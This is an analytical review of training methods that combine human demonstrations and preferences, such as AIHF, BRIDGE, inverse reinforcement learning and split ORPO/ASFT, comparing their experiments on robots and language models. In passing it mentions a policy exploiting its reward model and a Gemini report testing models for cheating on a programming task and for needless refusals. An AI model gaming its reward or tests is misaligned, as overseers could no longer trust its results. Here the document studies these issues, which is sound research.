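Li and colleagues tested AIHF on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper (a single leg that hops), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Walker2d (a flat two-legged walker). They trained an expert agent on the simulator's real reward and saved copies of it along the way. They took 10,000 demonstrations from the best copies and built 20,000 preferences from the poor and middling ones. The table gives the average real reward of each kind of data.

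| Task | Rejected | Preferred | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

The experiments compared AIHF with standard RLHF and with Inverse Preference Learning, a relative of DPO for tasks with many steps. Both baselines started from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, while AIHF started from a random one. Averaged over three runs, AIHF reached the highest reward. RLHF started well but did not improve on its cloned policy.

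The random start puts AIHF at a disadvantage, which makes its lead more impressive. It also means that the demonstrations influence AIHF only through the reward. The simulator's own reward measures the outcome, so a flawed reference scorer can't explain the result.

The data, however, put RLHF's reward model at an unusual disadvantage. On average, the demonstrations score between 7% and 23% higher than even the preferred trajectories. RLHF's reward model learned only to distinguish poor movement from middling movement, but was then used to improve a policy cloned from the better demonstrations. AIHF's reward model trained on the demonstrations as well. The distribution mismatch is real, but the experiment created it by sorting the data by quality, and did not include a staged baseline whose reward model also trains on the demonstrations.

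The experiment also lacks a baseline that uses inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations alone. The demonstrations came from the expert's best copies, so a reward learned only from them might have trained a policy as good as AIHF's. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that AIHF gained anything from the 20,000 preferences. Ibarz and colleagues did train agents on each kind of data alone, so their results better show what each contributes.

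All the data also came from copies of one agent in training, which were ranked by the real reward. The demonstrator and the judge therefore agreed perfectly about what counts as good walking. AIHF depends most on the assumption that the two agree, and the Atari contractors and the Fetch users gave reason to doubt it.

### Staying close to a cloned policy

A staged method can also make careful use of both datasets. BRIDGE, the algorithm in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025), first clones a policy from the demonstrations, then draws a boundary around it that should contain the expert's policy with high probability. It collects preferences only between policies inside this boundary, whose radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ demonstrations.

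They prove a bound on the regret over $T$ rounds of questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants:

$$R_T\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{T\,\log\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

The quantity $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the expert makes any of the moves that it ever makes at a given step. With 200 rounds, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 divides the first term by about four and the second by 10. With unlimited demonstrations the regret vanishes, because the theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the best possible policy, and enough demonstrations would reveal that policy without any questions. The theorem doesn't cover a demonstrator like the Enduro player, whom the agent ought to surpass.

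Over 20 random seeds, BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone or learning from preferences alone in two small grid-like worlds and two MuJoCo tasks, Reacher (a two-jointed arm) and Ant (a four-legged robot). The preferences came from the simulator's reward. In the MuJoCo tasks, BRIDGE picked from a prepared collection of copies of the cloned policy rather than training new policies. Some copies had a little random noise added to their parameters, and others had a lot. BRIDGE searched mainly among the copies with little noise, while the preference-only baseline searched them all. The result confirms that a good cloned policy is a good starting point for the search. The experiments did not compare BRIDGE with a method that learns one reward from both demonstrations and preferences.

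The boundary works only if the demonstrations are good. Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions in one of the small worlds with random ones and measured what share of candidate policies stayed inside:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

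A hundred times as many demonstrations ruled out most of the candidates when the data was clean, but almost none when a fifth of the actions were random. A boundary that is too tight is worse than one that is too loose, because it can exclude the best policy, and asking more questions cannot recover it. The staged pipeline has a milder form of this problem when SFT makes a good answer extremely improbable.

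The choice of features also affected the results. Reacher's real reward penalises harsh movements through the square of the action, which a weighted sum of average positions and actions can't express. With those general features, both BRIDGE and the baseline learned more slowly and ended with worse policies than with features built to match the real reward. DemPref's weighted sums have the same limitation, and someone teaching a robot arm at home has no real reward to build features from.

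### Corrections from people watching the robot

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually train them by behaviour cloning and have begun to add a preference stage. *STARE-VLA* (2025) describes the simplest way to do this as applying DPO's loss to whole trajectories, with a successful attempt preferred over a failed one at the same instruction. Because the label covers the entire attempt, if the arm grasps a cup well and then drops it, training makes the good grasp less probable along with the drop. *STARE-VLA* proposes splitting each attempt into parts, such as reaching and grasping, and comparing attempts part by part.

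Preference pairs are hard to collect on a real robot. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that an earlier method, GRAPE, needs successful and failed attempts under the same conditions, and considers this infeasible outside a simulator. Its own method instead uses interventions by a person who watches the robot work and takes over when something goes wrong.

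A person who intervenes while a robot is acting provides both a demonstration and a preference, because they show the robot what to do and imply that this is better than what it was doing. Interventions have two advantages over the data that AIHF uses. The demonstration starts from a state that the current policy reached, which is where a cloned policy most needs help. The person also saw the behaviour they rejected, so the algorithm doesn't have to assume, as AIHF does, that the demonstrator considered every possible behaviour. The disadvantage is that someone has to keep watching the robot.

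*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies this idea during reinforcement learning on five real-robot tasks. Its method, PACT, locates the part of an attempt that led to a human intervention and uses the implied preference to correct both the policy and the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The paper measures both the robot's success rate and how often people have to intervene, so its results include some of the human effort that simulated studies leave out.

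*Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model for robots jointly on how far a task has progressed in each frame of a video and on which of two whole attempts went better. It generates the comparisons automatically from existing recordings instead of asking people for preferences, so the model can learn from large and varied collections, including failed attempts. These labels indicate progress towards a goal, but not which of two successful movements a person would prefer.

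## Language-model experiments that compare joint with staged training

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on small Pythia models, using conversations about helpfulness, and on Mistral-7B, using machine-written chat data. AIHF had the highest average score in both settings. However, as with the walking robots, its reward model was trained on demonstrations that were not used to train the baselines' reward models. The details of the two set-ups and separate work on learning rewards from demonstrations alone give a rough idea of how much of AIHF's advantage comes from this extra data.

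### Pythia on helpful conversations

Anthropic's HH dataset (for "helpful and harmless") consists of conversations in which people chose between two answers from a language model. Li and colleagues divided the training data into demonstrations, preference pairs and a remainder that supplied only prompts for policy optimisation. Their main run used 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 pairs. They trained policies with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, both against a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. They used Beaver-7B, a separate reward model from Peking University, as the reference scorer. The table gives its average scores for the 1-billion-parameter policies.

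| Preference pairs | RLHF | AIHF | AIHF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.710 | 1.167 | 0.457 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 1.190 | 0.294 |

These gains are moderate. If Beaver's scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a judge whose preferences match them would choose the higher-scoring answer 61% of the time when the gap is 0.457 points, and 57% of the time when it is 0.294. AIHF with 5,000 comparisons also beat RLHF with 10,000, so the demonstrations helped AIHF more than another 5,000 comparisons helped RLHF.

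Doubling the number of preference pairs raised RLHF's score by 0.186 and AIHF's by only 0.023, which cut AIHF's lead by more than a third. This is consistent with demonstrations mainly making up for a shortage of preference pairs. Results at two dataset sizes can't show whether the lead would disappear with plentiful data. The shortage was artificial, since the full HH dataset has more than 150,000 pairs.

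### Where the HH demonstrations came from

Li and colleagues took the demonstrations for this experiment from the preferred answers in the dataset, choosing the 10,000 that Beaver scored highest. They then used Beaver to judge the finished policies. AIHF's reward model therefore learned to give high scores to the kind of answer that Beaver had scored highly. RLHF's reward model learned only from ordinary comparisons, whose labels apparently came from Anthropic's original crowdworkers, although RLHF's policy did see the selected answers during SFT. The test would have been fairer with a judge that hadn't been used to choose the data.

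In the original dataset, each of these answers was paired with a rejected one that the experiment did not use. A staged pipeline could have trained its reward model on those 10,000 pairs as well, for 20,000 in all, without a new method or new labels. If a second doubling helped RLHF as much as the first, its score would rise from 0.896 to 1.082, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to AIHF's 1.190. This extrapolates from only two points, and the benefit of more data usually shrinks, but pairs with unusually good winners might improve a reward model more than average pairs do.

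Using preferred answers as demonstrations also almost guarantees that the demonstrations match the judges' tastes. When contractors write their own answers, as they did for InstructGPT, a hurried writer may produce an answer that a judge would mark down. The HH experiment does not test how AIHF performs when demonstrations and preferences conflict in this way.

AIHF beat RLHF both when AIHF started from an SFT model trained on the 10,000 selected answers and when it started from one trained on every preferred answer in the dataset. RLHF started only from the first model, so the fair comparison is with the AIHF run that also started there. The learning curves also include only policy-optimisation steps, not the computation AIHF uses to update its reward.

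Li and colleagues found that AIHF's policy stayed closer than RLHF's, in KL divergence, to the SFT policy trained on the selected answers. A policy that exploits its reward model usually moves far from where it started, so this is some evidence that AIHF's higher score did not come from exploitation. However, AIHF's demonstration term pulls the policy towards the same answers the SFT policy was trained on, which would keep the distance small even if the reward model were inaccurate. AIHF also had a higher win rate against the SFT policy, but a win meant only a higher score from Beaver, so the win rate is not independent evidence.

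### Mistral-7B and the benchmark averages

The larger experiment began with a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The demonstrations came from a filtered version of UltraChat with about 200,000 conversations, all written by ChatGPT, so both kinds of feedback came from language models rather than people.

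The averages below are average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests covering science questions, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. "New answers" means the method samples from the policy during training.

| Method | Demonstrations in the objective | New answers | Separate reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | No | 63.19 |
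| Direct AIHF | Yes | No | No | 64.29 |
| Self-Play AIHF | Yes | Yes | No | 64.50 |
| AIHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | 64.75 |

AIHF scores 1.56 points higher than DPO. Direct AIHF, which adds an SFT term to DPO, scores 1.10 points higher than DPO, so it achieves about 70% of the improvement without training a reward model, drawing fresh samples or solving a bilevel problem.

The policy had already trained on the demonstrations in that SFT term, which came from UltraChat, before the experiment began. Training on them again probably kept it from forgetting some of what it had learned, which is the problem Fernando and colleagues designed ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT to reduce. Such forgetting would affect leaderboard scores, because the leaderboard tests knowledge and problem-solving that preference training can erode. But a staged pipeline could also repeat demonstrations by mixing some into its last stage.

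The remaining 0.46 points are too small to interpret with confidence. Four of the leaderboard's six tests have only about 800 to 1,300 questions each. Treating each question as an independent draw gives the six-test average a standard error of nearly half a point. Comparing models on the same questions removes part of that error, but a lead of 0.25 points over Self-Play AIHF is still weak evidence that a separate reward model helps. A nine-point gain on one test, with no gain on the others, would produce almost the whole lead over DPO.

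None of these tests measures whether people like a model's answers. A chatbot could learn to write a much better email to the professor without changing its score on school mathematics.

The experiment also has no ordinary staged baseline. The entry labelled RLHF is Zephyr-7B-beta, a public chat model from Hugging Face. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning against one. Both main baselines are therefore versions of DPO. AIHF also used DPO for its policy step, but on pairs of the policy's current answers (online DPO). A closer baseline would have fitted a reward model to UltraFeedback alone and then used the same online DPO, so that the two methods differed only in how they learned the reward.

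### The reward model on RewardBench

RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues use it to compare three reward models that started from the same SFT model: DPO's implicit reward, a reward model from ordinary Bradley-Terry training on UltraFeedback, and AIHF's reward model.

| Category | DPO's implicit reward | Preferences only | AIHF |
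|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.4% | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Hard chat | 55.9% | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| Safety | 64.1% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning | 47.3% | 69.2% | 76.8% |
| Average | 51.2% | 71.2% | 72.6% |

AIHF has the highest average but comes first in only one of the four categories, reasoning. It loses to the preference-only model by only two or three of the 358 ordinary chat pairs and five or six of the 456 hard ones, and DPO's implicit reward narrowly beats it on safety. The 7.5-point gain on reasoning accounts for AIHF's entire lead. Over the other three categories, the preference-only model averages 71.8% and AIHF 71.3%.

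It isn't obvious why general conversations from UltraChat should help a reward model with the reasoning category, which contains code and mathematics. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the faulty ones, so a reward model can score well partly by recognising who wrote an answer. AIHF's demonstration term trains this kind of recognition, since it contrasts ChatGPT's answers with those of a 7-billion-parameter model. The higher score may therefore reflect sensitivity to style as well as better judgement of mathematics. Separate results for code and mathematics would help to distinguish these explanations.

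DPO's implicit reward is a poor baseline here. It scores 37% on ordinary chat, where guessing would give 50% and the preference-only model gets 95%, which suggests a problem with how the reward was trained or calculated. Comparing AIHF with the preference-only model is more useful, but even that result may not carry over to finished policies, because RewardBench scores have been poor predictors of results after RLHF.

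### Whether the reward and the policy alternated

To train the AIHF reward model for this test, Zeng and colleagues paired each UltraChat demonstration with an answer from the base model, treated that answer as the rejected one, and trained on these pairs combined with UltraFeedback. They mention no later round in which an improved policy supplied new answers to reject, so they appear to have fit the reward model once, to a fixed dataset.

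If so, the RewardBench gain of 1.5 points comes from adding demonstrations to the reward model's training data, not from updating the reward and the policy together, because the policy did not change while the reward model trained. Developers with a staged pipeline could train the same reward model before optimising the policy.

If the joint model trained on one pair for each UltraFeedback prompt and all 200,000 UltraChat conversations, demonstrations would make up about three-quarters of its training pairs, and the preference-only model would have trained on a quarter as much data. Training the preference-only model on more comparisons, or on several passes through UltraFeedback, would show whether the demonstrations helped because of their content or only because they allowed more training.

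The same question affects how to interpret the leaderboard result. If the policy that averaged 64.75 trained against this reward model without further reward updates, the method tested at 7 billion parameters was a staged pipeline whose reward model was trained on demonstrations as well as preferences. Its lead over DPO would be evidence for using demonstrations in the reward, but the experiment would not test joint updating. If Li and colleagues did alternate the two steps for the policy, the lead combines the effects of joint updating and of using demonstrations in the reward.

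### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

Like the walking-robot experiment, the 7-billion-parameter comparisons lack a policy trained on a reward learned from demonstrations alone, so it is hard to tell how much the preferences contributed to AIHF's results.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested that method separately, with Pythia-1B on summaries of Reddit posts and with Mistral-7B on UltraChat. It had higher benchmark scores than SFT and SPIN, and higher win rates with ChatGPT as the judge.

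Besides the averages given earlier, the tutorial reports separate MT-Bench scores for Mistral-7B, out of ten, on each question's first turn and its follow-up.

| Policy | First turn | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

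Two rounds of IRL raised the average by 1.23 points without preference labels. After one round, SPIN matched IRL on the first turn, and IRL scored higher only on the follow-ups. A separate reward model therefore made little difference in the first round, although it may have helped IRL avoid the collapse that SPIN suffered in its second.

The two rounds of IRL also give the best available hint about joint updating. In the first round, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer the demonstrations to the SFT model's answers, then trained the policy against it. This round was staged training, with a reward learned from demonstrations instead of preferences, and it produced 0.96 of the 1.23 points. In the second round, they updated the reward model on the new policy's answers and trained the policy again, which added the other 0.27.

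Even the 0.27-point gain may not be due to the updated reward, because the policy also had a second round of training. Training the policy for the same extra time against the old reward would have separated the two effects. The gain is also small for an 80-question benchmark. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across questions, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.28, though the error in comparing two policies on the same questions is probably smaller.

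According to Zeng and colleagues, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) applied IRL to fixed SFT datasets without generating new answers during training, and maximised task performance while keeping the model's answers diverse. IRL can therefore get more out of demonstrations than SFT does, even when the reward is not trained on new answers from the policy.

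The reward model learned from demonstrations alone also scored higher on RewardBench than the implicit rewards of SFT and SPIN, but the comparison with SFT is uneven. Zeng and colleagues scored an answer under SFT by its log-probability, without subtracting its log-probability under a reference model. That score falls with every extra token, so it penalises long answers even when the length is useful. A polite reply to the professor with an explanation and a new date would usually score lower than a blunt five-word refusal. The RewardBench score may therefore understate how well the SFT model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

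Zeng and colleagues prove a result about how many demonstrations the method needs. Let $L$ be the expected log-likelihood of an expert's answers under the policy that a given reward implies, and let $\widehat L$ be the estimate from $n$ demonstrations. If rewards lie between 0 and $C_r$ and the reference policy gives every answer a log-probability of at least $C_p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

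$$|L-\widehat L|\le (C_r-C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $C_r=10$, $C_p=-500$ and 200,000 demonstrations, the two differ by at most about 1.5 with 95% probability, which is small when a typical answer has a log-likelihood of minus a few hundred. However, the result applies to a reward chosen before seeing the data, and training picks the reward that fits the demonstrations best, so it can still overfit them. The result also covers only how well the policy predicts the expert's answers, so the MT-Bench scores are better evidence that the answers improved.

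### A reward model fitted once to both datasets

To separate the effects of extra data and joint updating, a developer would fit one reward model to the preference pairs and the demonstrations, freeze it, and then optimise the policy in the usual way. The SFT model would generate the rejected responses to pair with the demonstrations. Everything else would match AIHF, including the starting policy, the reference policy, β, the weight on the demonstrations and the number of policy updates.

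| Method | Data for the reward model | Reward during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Preferences | Frozen |
| Pooled control | Preferences and demonstrations | Frozen |
| AIHF | Preferences and demonstrations | Updated on the policy's answers |

A fourth method that updates a reward learned only from a fixed set of preferences is unnecessary, because the reward depends on the policy only through the demonstration term.

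If $S$ is a method's score, AIHF's lead splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{AIHF}}-S_{\text{RLHF}}=\underbrace{\big(S_{\text{pooled}}-S_{\text{RLHF}}\big)}_{\text{demonstrations in the reward}}+\underbrace{\big(S_{\text{AIHF}}-S_{\text{pooled}}\big)}_{\text{updating during policy training}}$$

In the HH experiment with 10,000 pairs, the left-hand side is 0.294. Li and colleagues did not run the pooled control, so updating could account for all of this or none of it, or could even have made the policy worse. The tutorial's reward model for RewardBench appears to be the one required for the control at 7 billion parameters. The remaining work would be to train one policy against that model and another against a version that keeps updating.

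Updating the reward model could well help. A network can often tell demonstrations from SFT answers by superficial features, such as a friendly opening. If the policy learns to copy these features, a frozen reward model would keep rewarding it for them. But friendly openings would no longer separate the demonstrations from the policy's answers, so an updated reward model would have to rely on some other difference.

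Repeated updates might also help because the policy is trained against a series of different reward models, which may have contributed to Ackermann and colleagues' gains. To test this, a developer could keep training the reward model during policy optimisation but always use the old SFT answers as the rejected ones. If that worked as well as AIHF, the benefit would not come from using the policy's current answers.

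The pooled control could fix errors that the SFT policy makes often, but it would probably miss very rare ones. In the example of the student's email, the SFT policy invents a family emergency once in a hundred answers. If the developer pairs 10,000 demonstrations with 10,000 SFT answers, the invented emergency appears in about 100 of the rejected answers and in none of the demonstrations. The reward model therefore learns to give it a lower reward before policy optimisation begins, and freezing the reward does no harm. But suppose the SFT policy gives some other bad answer only once in a million attempts. The 10,000 samples have a 1% chance of including it, so the pooled fit would almost certainly miss it, whereas AIHF could lower its reward once the policy began to produce it.

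How much this matters depends on β. Suppose the frozen reward model scores the rare answer three points above every other answer. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the answer's odds by about 400 but still gives it only 0.04% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 10¹³ and the optimal policy almost always gives that answer, although training might never sample it. A comparison with a strong KL penalty could therefore show no difference between AIHF and the pooled control, even if updating the reward matters a great deal under a weak penalty. The control has to be run at several values of β, and the policies compared both at the same KL distance and at the end of training.

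## Tuned comparisons and published training recipes

The strongest evidence for keeping SFT and preference learning in separate stages comes from experiments that compare methods that merge the two with staged versions of the same methods, tuning both. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ORPO and ASFT, the two losses that treat the preferred response in each pair as a demonstration.

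### Splitting ORPO and ASFT into two stages

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In split runs, the SFT stage trained on the preferred responses from those same pairs, so it added no data. Split runs made one pass of SFT and one of preference training, while merged runs made one or two passes through the pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and on ArenaHard, a similar test with harder prompts.

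| Starting model | Final loss | ORPO, AlpacaEval | ORPO, ArenaHard | ASFT, AlpacaEval | ASFT, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT and preference terms | 14.8% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT | SFT and preference terms | 13.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT | Preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% |

SFT alone scored 6.7% on AlpacaEval and 3.5% on ArenaHard, while DPO after SFT scored 23.4% and 17.5%. Splitting brought ORPO level with DPO on AlpacaEval and close to it on ArenaHard. ASFT gained less from splitting.

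An earlier SFT stage raised scores only when Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed the SFT term from the final loss, so imitation seems to have interfered with preference learning when the two ran together. They note that both preference terms already raise the probability of the preferred response, which makes the SFT term redundant. Redundancy alone would not lower ORPO's score by ten points. The drop may be because the SFT term pushes up the log-probability of every preferred response equally hard throughout training, whereas ORPO's preference term fades once the model ranks a pair correctly, so imitation would dominate training late in the run.

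Gorbatovski and colleagues may have missed a better merged loss because they did not test small weights on the SFT term. For the runs that started from the base model, they tried three learning rates and four weights on the preference term, from 0.1 to 1, and the largest weight worked best. Relative to the preference term, the SFT term therefore had a weight of 1, 2, 5 or 10 in the merged runs and zero in the split ones, which left the range between 0 and 1 untested. Meta used a weight in that range for Llama 3 in 2024. After a separate SFT stage, it trained the model with DPO plus an SFT term on the preferred responses, weighted at 0.2, partly to keep the probability of those responses from falling. The weights are not directly comparable, because DPO and ORPO score responses on different scales, but Meta's recipe shows that a developer can keep the stages and still use a joint loss in the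 last one.

### Tuning every method

ORPO and ASFT normally have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log-odds in the preference term, so that every method had a comparable setting to tune. Tuning β on Llama 3.1 8B raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. When Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, tuning raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43. Without tuning, ASFT would have won about 44% of those comparisons, not far above the 36% for SFT alone, so a researcher could easily have dismissed it.

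They then compared eight preference losses, all after a separate SFT stage. They tried at least six values of β and several learning rates for nearly every loss, and the whole project used about 651 GPU-days. On the Llama models, β ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and mostly from 0.05 to 2 for ORPO and ASFT. On the Qwen models, ORPO's β ranged from 0.0005 to 10. In the table, the chat columns show length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback. The mathematics column shows average accuracy on six tests with checkable answers.

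| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO, split | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
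| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT, split | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

Most of the claimed advantages of one loss over another disappear. At 8 billion parameters and above, a gap remains between the first four losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and the last four, which score each response separately. The gap averages 5.1 points on Llama 8B chat. Mistral 7B shows the same division, while the 3B models and Qwen 2.5 7B show little or none.

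Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate-score losses use up model capacity on raising or lowering the scores of both responses to a prompt together, which doesn't help rank them. Results from training tiny networks on artificial data were consistent with this. AIHF's training does not encourage such shifts in its explicit reward, because both of its terms depend only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. ASFT's poor results are therefore no reason to expect AIHF to do badly.

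The results are stronger evidence that baselines need tuning. The best β for DPO varied from 0.003 to 0.1 across the models and tasks, a factor of more than 30. An experimenter who reuses β from another paper can easily create a gap larger than the one between AIHF and DPO on the leaderboard.

### How many demonstrations the first stage needs

Splitting the methods also let Gorbatovski and colleagues vary the amount of SFT data separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 conversations, then applied each preference loss with the settings that had worked best after full SFT. With 5 to 10% of the conversations (roughly 10,000 to 20,000), the final models reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. Models trained from the base model without SFT did much worse.

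This is a good argument for a small SFT stage if a developer has a limited budget. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more to collect than preferences, so the savings could be large. It also weakens the case for merging the stages to get more from demonstrations, if the model would learn little from the other 90%.

But the flat curve could also mean that SFT cannot extract what those demonstrations contain. In the tutorial's Mistral experiment, the model did learn more from UltraChat when inverse reinforcement learning followed SFT. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could vary the number of demonstrations given to the reward model while holding the SFT data fixed.

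### Why these results do not test AIHF

ORPO and ASFT, like AIHF, aim to avoid separate stages, but they share little of its mechanism. They have no explicit reward, never sample from the policy and use no separate demonstrations. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that their conclusions apply to fixed preference data and don't automatically extend to methods that generate new answers during training.

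The results give some reason to doubt that a large SFT term helps in Direct AIHF, whose loss is the most similar to these. They don't settle the question even for Direct AIHF, because demonstrations on other prompts can prevent forgetting in a way that repeating the preferred responses cannot. A tuned test would start from an SFT model, vary the weight of the SFT term from zero upwards, and retune β at each weight.

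### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

Win rates don't show what a model learns at each stage. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied one part of this in *Value Drifts* by tracking the opinions that models express during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with the classification 92% of the time.

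SFT changed these opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and most of the change happened in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

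Preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's HH data changed much less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which fits most of their results. But on climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, shifts comparable to some of those from SFT.

The stability appears to come mainly from the data. In most pairs from these datasets, the preferred and rejected responses take similar positions and differ in style or length. Training on such pairs doesn't teach a reward model to favour one position over another, and when two positions get equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the odds between them as they were after SFT. A model trained jointly on demonstrations and preferences would also have to learn its opinions from the demonstrations, because the preference pairs contain no information about which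 position is better.

Bhatia and colleagues tested this explanation with 9,453 artificial pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, and PPO moved it further when the KL penalty was weaker. The preference stage can therefore reverse what the model learned in SFT, but the result depends heavily on the algorithm and on β. This supports the earlier concern that a fixed β determines how much the demonstrations count, although none of these runs used a joint method, which might have balanced demonstrations and preferences better.

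Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a similar pattern in much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had gone through all the later training. Both scored similarly on tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task and choices in ethical dilemmas. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. This implies that developers can't count on the later stages of the pipeline to correct errors in the SFT data.

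### What developers publish

Developers of large models nearly always train in stages, but the classic sequence of SFT, reward modelling and policy optimisation is now one pattern among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning (RL), summarises the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made RL on reasoning problems popular. DeepSeek used a small SFT stage, then RL, then more SFT on the RL model's best outputs, then RL again. The guide describes this as a loop in which each stage supplies material for the next.

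Newer recipes vary the order further. The table covers *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Recipe | Order of stages | Form of imitation after SFT or RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | SFT on the model's own best outputs |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | SFT and RL for each specialist model, then distillation | Distillation |
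| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | SFT, RL, training of twelve specialists, then distillation | SFT for the specialists, then distillation |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT, distillation, RL | Distillation |
| *K2-Horizon*, three of six sizes | RL, then SFT | SFT on outputs of other models |

The distillation here is "on-policy", meaning that the student model writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model would have given to each next token. Unlike ordinary SFT, this gives the student a demonstration at every point it reaches itself, which reduces the mismatch between the demonstrations and the student's own behaviour without a reward model. It requires a teacher that can respond to any text, which a fixed set of human demonstrations can't do.

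In *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers also separated something they had previously combined, replacing an earlier stage of RL on mixed tasks with distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the opposite choice. After SFT, its developers ran a single RL stage on all kinds of tasks together, including mathematics, programming, chat and safety. "Joint" here refers to combining tasks, which is not evidence about whether demonstrations and preferences should share a reward.

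*K2-Horizon* puts SFT after RL for its models with 375, 7 and 3.7 billion parameters. Fernando and colleagues proved that forgetting can occur with a similar order, but their proof concerns DPO, while the K2-Horizon developers trained on tool-using and reasoning tasks. Two other sizes went directly from earlier training to SFT without RL, and the smallest had no SFT.

The recipes also differ in how they keep training data close to the current model. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of SFT and DPO, and in each round it collected new preferences on its latest models' answers. The Nemotron developers updated their RL tasks using recent collections. In RL, the policy's answers are always new, but the tasks and any learned reward model can be out of date. *Muse Glimmer 30B* combines learned reward models, including ones for human feedback, with automatic checkers and measures of task success.

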